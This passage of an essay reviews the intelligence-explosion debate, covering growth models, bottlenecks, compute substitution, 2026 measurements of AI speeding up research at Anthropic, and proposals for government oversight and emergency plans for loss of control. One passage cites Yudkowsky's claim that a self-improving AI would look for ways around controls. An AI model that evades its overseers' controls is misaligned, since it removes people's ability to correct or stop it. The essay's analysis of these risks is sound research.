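For example, suppose each round makes AI 10 percent better, the first round takes a year, and each later round is 10 percent shorter than the one before. If this continued forever, infinitely many rounds would fit into ten years. If no round can take less than a month, there is no singularity. Rounds reach that minimum after a little over nine years, when AI is about ten times as good as at the start. From then on it improves by as large a percentage each month as it did in the whole first year, which is more than threefold a year, until it nears the ceiling and progress slows.

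The phases depend on the assumption that each round brings the same percentage gain, which is Chalmers's proportionality thesis. If the gains shrink quickly enough, phase 2 never happens. Ord also stresses that an explosion might stop well below the highest possible intelligence, for instance at the limit of what neural networks on silicon chips can do.

The absence of a singularity does not reassure him. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

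### When infinity is an artefact

Some quantities, like the score of Hutter's chess program, can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Engineers often rate a machine by its *mean time between failures*. An AI that does one task an hour and gets 99 percent of them right fails about once every 100 hours. At 99.9 percent, it fails once every 1,000 hours. At 100 percent, it never fails, so its mean time between failures is infinite. A graph of this quantity has a singularity there, even though the AI's accuracy rose only from 99.9 to 100 percent.

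Ord compares this with the physics of black holes. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild found a solution to Einstein's equations that contained an infinity at the edge of a black hole, and physicists took decades to show that it came only from his choice of coordinates. But no change of coordinates removes the infinity at the centre.

Many changes of scale don't affect whether there is a singularity. Replacing A with its logarithm turns exponential growth into linear growth, as with chess ratings, but if A goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. A singularity can appear on one scale and not on another only if the first can rise without limit while the second stays below some maximum, as the percentage of correct answers does.

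Efficiency, the quantity in most of the recent models, may have this problem. Ord notes that today's training methods work best where a computer can check the answers. Even with unlimited efficiency, an AI trained this way might not excel at work that a computer can't check, so it could still fall short of people at some things after the "singularity" in its efficiency.

The same caution applies to a popular measure of AI progress from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that an AI can complete at a set success rate. An AI with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of computer work in METR's test at any length, but it might still be uncreative or slow to learn from new experience. Ord also thinks a rise in such a measure is unlikely to shrink generation times rapidly, because an AI that can work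 for longer without failing does not necessarily finish a round of research sooner.

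## Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits

The growth equations allow an intelligence explosion, but they can't show that improvements will keep coming fast enough to sustain one. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that they will. Some of these would only slow or cap an explosion, while others could prevent one.

### The burden of proof

The first reason is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Many things grow rapidly for a while, but very few keep doing so across several orders of magnitude. Thorstad therefore starts with a low probability for the singularity hypothesis, and thinks that showing the hypothesis is possible does little to raise that probability.

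That seems fair, but stronger claims need more evidence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. This is a much weaker claim than Chalmers's prediction of AI++, or superintelligence.

Robin Hanson put a similar challenge to Eliezer Yudkowsky in a 2008 exchange of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined a company called UberTool pitching an investor on a plan to use its tools to improve its tools, in private, until it could dominate most industries. He asked what would convince the investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Hanson counted at most three occasions in history when a burst of mutually improving tools had greatly changed the growth rate of the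 world economy.

Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help people build better ones. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson argued that this was because a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

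Yudkowsky replied that the important factor is how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its next step. A computer mouse may speed up an engineer's work without changing the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that designs a better AI has improved the designer. This is a good reason not to treat Engelbart as a close precedent. Hanson's point about small insights is still an argument against a lone programmer setting off an intelligence explosion in a basement, but a weaker one against a large company doing so. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

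### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish to catch go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

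His main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in this field fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same rate only because the industry was doing about eighteen times as much research by the end of that period.

Thorstad points out that replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the problem, because ideas would still get harder to find. But AI could greatly increase the number of researchers, and the Moore's law figures show how much difference this might make. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21.5 times over the period, a three-million-fold improvement. Research rose eighteen-fold over those doublings, or about 14 percent for each one. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips,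 each doubling could have doubled their number, far more than the 14 percent increase required.

So the best-known case of falling research productivity is compatible with an explosion. Rising difficulty would prevent one only if it outpaced the supply of research labour, a condition that *r* expresses in the growth equations. For AI software, the margin looks much narrower than for chips. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI, using a version of *r* in which values above 1 mean acceleration. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

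Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who made those estimates, say in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. If the true value is below 1, automating AI research would still boost progress, but the effect would fade.

### The tenth that stays slow

A process can go no faster than its slowest essential step allows. Suppose one round of AI research takes 100 days and AI can speed up the work that fills 90 of them. If AI does that work ten times faster, it takes 9 days. The other 10 days don't change, so the round takes 19 days and is about 5.3 times as fast. If AI does the work a thousand times faster, the round still takes just over 10 days, because speeding up nine-tenths of a process can never make the whole more than ten times faster.

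Thorstad takes this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. It implies a limit on speed, but a tenfold speed-up would still be dramatic, and the limit rises if AI learns to do more of the work. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, whose builders controlled it with cadmium-covered rods. Unlike uranium, which will not push a rod back out, an AI trying to improve itself would look for ways around an obstacle.

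Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models how quickly the cap would have to rise. In the model, AI has to become able to do a larger share of research tasks and also get more work out of each chip. With efficiency gains alone, research is eventually held up by the tasks only people can do, while AI that only becomes able to do more tasks spreads the same chips more thinly.

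If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and has unlimited chips to do them with, research in this model speeds up by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for less work on another. If it can't at all, σ is 0, and automating nine-tenths of the tasks gives a maximum of ten, as in the example above. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the maximum is about 370. The tenfold limit is therefore much less certain than the arithmetic makes it seem. A team with almost unlimited help on nine-tenths of its work may find ways to need less of the remaining tenth.

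Tadepalli then fits the model to data on recent AI progress. An explosion requires two numbers to exceed 1. The estimate for the share of tasks is 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22), while the estimate for efficiency is only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulated futures. This result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

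Some steps also have to happen in order. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test each change before they know what to do next. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models leave this out. In those models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor whether there are a thousand or a billion.

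The outcome then depends on how quickly people and machines get better at dividing up research and combining the results. If this ability keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, an explosion happens as the standard models predict. If it lags somewhat, the explosion is slower. If it lags far enough, automation produces faster exponential growth but no explosion. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied which of these is likely.

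Training runs are currently the most obvious delay, and can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could keep improving the same model after its main training, or make training more efficient, but they find no direct evidence of how much this would help.

### Whether thinking can replace chips

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Tadepalli leaves this out of the model. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether a shortage of chips would stop an explosion, using a standard formula from economics:

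speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the computing power for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, both set to 1 today. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With K fixed at 1, the speed can then never exceed (½)^(1/ρ), however many or clever the researchers become. Economists usually report the *elasticity of substitution*, which is 1/(1 − ρ) and measures how easily one input replaces the other.

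| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed with today's chips |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | about 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | no maximum |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, used an estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that, if AI research is similar, a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold.

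Forethought doubts that estimates of ρ from factories are a good guide to an intelligence explosion. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Their estimates also capture the effect of adding workers, but not of making them cleverer or faster. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

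A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative, and that these experiments keep getting bigger. But according to Forethought, the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. If progress strictly depended on these experiments, it should have slowed.

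The only direct estimates for AI companies conflict on how easily computing power can replace labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. On a simple reading, this means that chips replace labour easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. But if researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, each experiment became more expensive, and the estimate drops to about zero, which would make extra thinking almost useless without extra chips.

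The data are too weak to settle the matter. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

If research needs ever larger experiments, the shortage of chips is probably the obstacle most likely to prevent a software explosion. If it needs them only a little, the shortage limits progress only at a late stage. Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and the exact value within that range makes little difference until AI supplies about 100,000 times as much research labour as people do. It estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance of an explosion despite these bottlenecks, defining an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in training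 power, adjusted for better software, within a year and without new hardware.

Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI can generate its own training data where a computer can check the results, but in biology it may have to wait for laboratory experiments. Forethought is sceptical that a data shortage would stop an explosion from accelerating. A shortage might still make progress uneven, with AI advancing rapidly only in fields where feedback is fast.

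### Heat, money and atoms

Physical limits will certainly stop growth eventually. Thorstad again uses Moore's law as his example. Packing more transistors onto a chip takes more energy and risks overheating it, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Building hardware also takes time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates about two years for a significant upgrade to a chip factory and four to five years for Hyperion, a very large data centre that Meta is building. Delays like these would slow any intelligence explosion that depended on more or better chips, but would not stop one that came from better software on existing chips.

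Software also has limits. Ord lists those of neural networks, gaps in the training data and the energy of a single star. The gaps in the data could matter long before the star's energy does, but nobody knows how soon. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. On those figures, software alone probably wouldn't make AI progress anywhere near infinite, but it could still leave governments very little time to react.

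### More power, slightly better results

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than computing power. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and it is hard to say what that could mean.

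Ord has a good answer for chess and Go. The Elo scale is logarithmic, and each gain of 400 points makes the odds of beating a given opponent ten times better. A program whose odds improve from 10 to 1 to 100 to 1, and then to 1,000 to 1, therefore appears to make steady linear progress, so the scale can't show that returns are diminishing. But Ord doesn't show that the odds are the better measure of intelligence, and the answer doesn't cover weather forecasts or oil reservoirs.

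Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is now a candidate. Tadepalli reports that it has doubled every four to seven months, although it covers a limited range of computer work.

Yudkowsky shows how an explosion would fail if returns were logarithmic. Suppose an AI puts 1,000 units of thinking into improving itself and gains the logarithm of that, which is 3. With 1,003 units, it gains 3.001, so reinvesting has achieved almost nothing. He calls this an "intelligence fizzle".

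He thinks human evolution is evidence against the idea that each step up in intelligence takes exponentially more effort. If it did, evolution should have taken far longer to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans than from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not take ten times as long. People also achieved agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, which an AI might be able to do.

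Yudkowsky himself calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is some evidence that intelligence did not become dramatically harder to improve on the way to the human level. It provides little evidence about what happens above that level, and the brains that evolution produced did not design the next ones.

Logarithmic returns might also matter less if AI progress mainly increases the number of AI systems rather than their intelligence, as in the growth models based on efficiency. Tadepalli doubts that numbers can replace ability, since enough first-year computer science students could then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If Tadepalli is right, intelligence could rise too slowly for the explosion Good had in mind, even while the number of competent AI researchers grew explosively.

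### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defended a fast explosion with this formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power is* the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. An intelligence explosion needs a lot of optimization power while recalcitrance stays low.

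Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, or little resistance to improvement. For example, engineers who had just built the first working copy of a brain could quickly simplify it, and an AI could absorb the whole Library of Congress or run on more hardware. Thorstad finds these scenarios plausible but sees no reason to think the gains would be large and lasting enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom also suggested that a single clever insight about software might be enough. Thorstad replies that this only restates the hope of an explosion, and he is right that Bostrom gives no evidence for it.

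The 18-month example is more precise. Suppose people working at a constant rate double a system's intelligence, I, every 18 months. At I = 2 the system gains twice as many units a month as it did at I = 1, for the same effort, so each unit costs half as much. Recalcitrance is therefore proportional to 1/I. Now let the system join in, starting with as much design effort as the people and contributing more in proportion to its intelligence. The formula becomes

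dI/dt = aI(1 + I)

where *a* is ln 2/18 per month. Intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months, by which time people working alone would only have doubled it once.

Bostrom based the 18-month doubling on Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteen-fold rather than staying constant, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising. The effort needed for each *doubling* did rise, but Bostrom's formula uses the effort needed for each *unit* of improvement, which fell. By 2014 the industry was putting in 18 times as much research as in 1971 and adding about three million times as many transistors to a chip each year, so each extra transistor took about 1/165,000 as much effort. With this correction, Bostrom's calculation reaches infinity after about 23 months instead of 18.

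Thorstad's other objection, that transistors are not intelligence, is much stronger. If intelligence rises by one unit each time hardware doubles, then a unit took eighteen times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971. On this measure recalcitrance was rising after all, and if it kept rising at that rate, the system's own contribution would soon fall behind and progress would slow. Bostrom's example works if a machine's ability to design rises roughly in line with its computing power, but not if it rises only with the logarithm of that power.

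## What the automation of AI research shows so far

For Good's loop to work, AI must do research that improves AI, and the improved AI must speed up research by more than the rising difficulty slows it down. During 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators published measurements of how far this has gone. AI now does a substantial part of AI research, and at least one leading company seems to be making progress about twice as fast as before. It is much harder to establish whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

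### How much of the work AI does

Chan and 21 colleagues warn that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. The group includes neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Their paper of 28 September 2026 collects the companies' own figures on automation. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent.

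Neither figure measures how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The increase from 1 percent to 26 percent in five months is more striking than the 26 percent itself.

Chan and colleagues also cite a September report from OpenAI that its systems routinely complete tasks that would take staff days. How much time this saves depends on how often the systems fail, because people still have to check the results. Suppose a researcher gives an AI a hundred three-hour tasks and needs half an hour to check each one. If the AI succeeds at 20 of them, it saves 60 hours, but checking all hundred takes 50, so the net gain is 10 hours. If it succeeds at 40, it saves 120 hours and checking still takes 50, so the net gain is 70 hours.

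### What AI researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of this automation happened, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or nonprofits. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student doubted that language models would produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas those are. Two participants thought producing ideas would be easy for AI and telling the good ones from the bad would be harder.

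Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers said they had seen earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong. Sceptics answered that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors.

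Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many of their participants through papers and workshops on self-improvement or through personal recommendations, so these numbers don't show what AI researchers in general believe. The participants also said what evidence to look for, and some of it now exists. Several mentioned coding ability or the length of the tasks that AI can complete by itself. One suggested waiting for AI that made researchers ten times as productive.

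### Whether progress has sped up

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

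METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

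The public can check only part of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may not extend to messier work. He still thinks the central finding is significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

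### Chips, money and AI labour

Progress can also speed up because a company buys more chips or because its staff find a better method. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of its four measures at around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Several things changed within the same few months, including how much computing power models used to answer and how much companies relied on reinforcement learning, and none of these changes required AI to do the research. The fourth measure, a test in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

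METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the more recent acceleration at Anthropic. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Taken literally, the 80 percent estimate means that if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, it would have risen by only 20 percent without AI.

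Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves to double the pace of progress. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose each used to triple every year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, methods have to improve 27-fold, which is three triplings a year instead of one.
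2. Finding better methods takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. The labour needed to keep up the new pace has therefore grown since the acceleration began.

Cotra estimates two to three for the first step, which gives four to nine for the second, and arrives at a final figure of about ten. Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve. Either number would meet the milestone that one of Field and colleagues' participants proposed. But people's guesses about their own productivity are weak evidence, and each step of the calculation depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

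A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reconcile with the 26 percent of work that AI completed mostly by itself in August. Even if that part took no time, people would have to do the remaining 74 percent more than seven times as fast. AI may help them that much, and its share of the work may have grown by October, but nobody has shown either.

If software progress has tripled, some estimates of how easily labour can substitute for chips are too low. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour could never more than double software progress on a given supply of chips. Epoch AI's figure of 0.7 would still be consistent with a tripling, since it allows about a fivefold increase.

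Money also pays for AI labour. A company can get more research out of AI by improving it or by running more copies on more chips. Only the improvement is part of Good's loop, because buying more copies would add research even if AI never got better. An estimate of how much acceleration is "due to AI" does not separate the two effects.

### Naam's case against a runaway loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but doubts that even fully autonomous self-improvement would become a runaway process. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates from current data that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

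The estimate compares how much improvement the loop returns with how much it would need to return to sustain itself. If a loop that just sustains itself turns each improvement into another of the same size, a loop a tenth to a fifth as strong would turn a 10 percent improvement into a further 1 to 2 percent, then a fraction of a percent. The total would never exceed about 12.5 percent.

Naam argues that the loop is so weak because impressive benchmark results bring sharply diminishing returns in real research, and because keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. He also thinks OpenAI's own data show a weak loop.

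The estimates of *r* that Chan and colleagues cite, 1.2 to 1.9, are all above the threshold of 1. If Naam's estimate also applies to fully automated research, the two sides' estimates differ by a factor of at least six. A gap that large is unlikely to come from measurement error alone and probably reflects different assumptions about how much progress a given amount of research effort produces. No one has yet observed a fully automated AI laboratory.

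Naam also argued, in late September 2026, that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, makes that claim hard to maintain but doesn't quite refute it, since the lowest of METR's figures, 1.1, would mean almost no acceleration.

Even if progress has sped up, Naam's estimate of the loop's strength could still be right, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can speed up progress for a while.

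Suppose AI takes over all the research at a company and progress immediately becomes twice as fast. The first day would look the same whether *r* is 0.7 or 1.2. But according to the growth equation, if the supply of chips stays fixed, by the time software is ten times as efficient, progress will be back to its old speed if *r* is 0.7 and more than three times that speed if *r* is 1.2.

Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation of the acceleration at Anthropic leads to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new data may not settle the matter, because people who expect a plateau and people who expect an explosion start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Naam wrote that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

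### What the 22 researchers propose

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before anyone knows whether an intelligence explosion will happen. They cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They also calculate that progress might become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, so that a year's worth of advances would take about five weeks. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that the researchers consider an explosion far from certain and say that factors such as computing constraints, diminishing returns and slow training runs could prevent one.

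Their most immediate proposal is for governments to see what is happening inside the companies. Auditors would work there, and the companies would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their AI is improving, how they divide their research spending, and whether they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. This would address a weakness of METR's assessment, in which Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see.

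The researchers also want governments to develop ways to control an explosion. These include safety requirements for continued development, isolated networks for AI research, the option of shutting down dangerous experiments, and international agreements to slow down if necessary, with tools to verify compliance. To prepare the rest of society, they recommend emergency plans for cyberattacks, biological incidents, sudden job losses and loss of control over AI.

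One of their suggestions is a speed limit on the growth of AI's capabilities, which would require an agreed way to measure that growth. Field and colleagues' participants disagreed about fixed thresholds, though almost all favoured more transparency. A forecasting researcher among them said that the more concrete a threshold is, the less it has to do with the risk it is meant to capture.

Anthropic already has such a threshold in its safety policy. According to Cotra, it applies when AI progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that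 the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. The measured speed-up could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so Anthropic and METR can disagree in good faith about whether it has passed 2.

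## Whether a break in history can be predicted

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a paper entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, had collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They fitted a hyperbola to them, the kind of curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Their formula was

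N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people alive in year t. The curve typically came within about 7 percent of the estimates. They calculated that Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
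| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The real population kept up with the formula for decades. Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in 1987 called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population was still ahead in 1994, according to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* By 2020 the formula's figure was more than three times the real population.

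The fit was good partly because the idea behind it was sensible. Crowding slows growth among most animals, but von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with nature and grows faster. This amounts to an r of about 2 in the growth equation used for an intelligence explosion, with people in place of AI.

The forecast was wrong because population growth stopped speeding up. It peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and is now below 1 percent, while the formula required about 14 percent in 2020. At that rate, every woman aged 15 to 49 would have been having a baby about every 20 months.

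*End of the world in 2026?* blames the model's lack of any limit on resources. But the population fell below the predicted curve long before people ran out of food or space, mostly because they chose to have fewer children. In Chalmers's terms, this was a motivational defeater. The 1960 paper had proposed reducing the average family to just over two children as a remedy. That is roughly today's world average, and outside China it was reached mostly without enforcement.

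The date was also less certain than the fit suggested. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that moving doomsday to about 2100 and adjusting the exponent still gives a reasonable curve.

### Kurzweil's exponential and Modis's S-curve

Ray Kurzweil makes a similar argument about technology. In a passage quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he writes, "People intuitively assume that the current rate of progress will continue". He argues from history that the rate itself rises, and he calls this the law of accelerating returns.

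Kurzweil accepts that any single technology improves quickly before levelling off, in an S-shaped curve. But a new technology then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and he thinks progress across the whole sequence stays exponential. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he extends this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to a singularity in the mid-2040s.

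The evidence for Kurzweil's claim is strong in computing. The economist William Nordhaus found that the cost of a standard calculation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. But the claim covers progress in general, which is much harder to measure.

Kurzweil estimated that the progress of the whole twentieth century would have taken only 20 years at the pace of the year 2000. The next step of that size would take 14 years, and the one after that seven. The historian Michael Bess objects in an online appendix, *Appendix L*, that this quickly becomes absurd if taken literally. If every step took half as long as the last, progress would indeed become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil's figures of 14 and seven years also roughly fit a pace that doubles every ten years. The steps would then take about 12.5, 6.6 and 4.5 years, and so on, and progress would never become infinite.

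Kurzweil supports the longer trend with a list of milestones that come closer and closer together, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled the data, later wrote a chapter attacking Kurzweil's conclusion. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) lists the data's weaknesses. Modis had merged 302 events from 15 timelines into 28 milestones, but only 12 of the timelines were independent. One consisted of his own guesses, and another was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

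Modis also wonders whether the acceleration is an illusion. Someone once told him he should have included Facebook, and he asks whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. People notice and remember recent events more than distant ones, which could produce the whole pattern by itself.

His list looks suspiciously like this. Between the first rock art and the transistor, each milestone is on average about twice as old as the next. A person who remembered history in this way would see milestones get closer together towards the present, no matter when that person lived, so a similar list drawn up in 1900 would have pointed to a singularity in about 1900. Acceleration could still be real. Population and economic output did grow faster and faster for centuries, and nobody had to choose milestones to measure them.

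Modis's main objection is that every exponential trend turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. The simplest S-curve, the logistic, has the formula

X = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when growth reaches half the ceiling, and α measures how steep the curve is. The speed of growth depends on how much has happened and how much remains. Early on, almost everything remains, so the curve looks exponential. The matching exponential is too high by a fraction p/(1 − p) when growth has reached a share p of the ceiling. The error is 1 percent at 1 percent of the ceiling, 15 percent at 13 percent of the ceiling, and 100 percent at the halfway point. Modis found that an exponential fitted American oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve did.

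Modis is right that a good exponential fit cannot show that a trend has no ceiling, but he goes wrong in estimating how near the ceiling is. He argues that an exponential trend can grow by at most another factor of about 14 once it seriously affects society. If an exponential still fits well, the ceiling must be at least several times higher than the present level, but it could be a million times higher.

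His own curves illustrate the problem. An S-curve fitted to world population since 1900 levels off this century, but one fitted to the last 2,000 years levels off at 1.75 trillion people in about 2700. The S-curve fitted to his milestones puts the fastest change in the mid-1990s and, because the curve is symmetrical, the end of the universe about 15 billion years from now.

S-curves have sometimes worked well. One that Modis fitted to data up to 1988 correctly forecast that AIDS would level off at just over 2 percent of American deaths. But he also expected internet use in the United States to stop at 72 percent of the population, and Fisher and Severini put it at about 92 percent. In 2012 he thought the number of transistors on a processor would grow less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. Intel's largest processor then had about 3 billion, and by 2022 the best chips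 had 114 billion.

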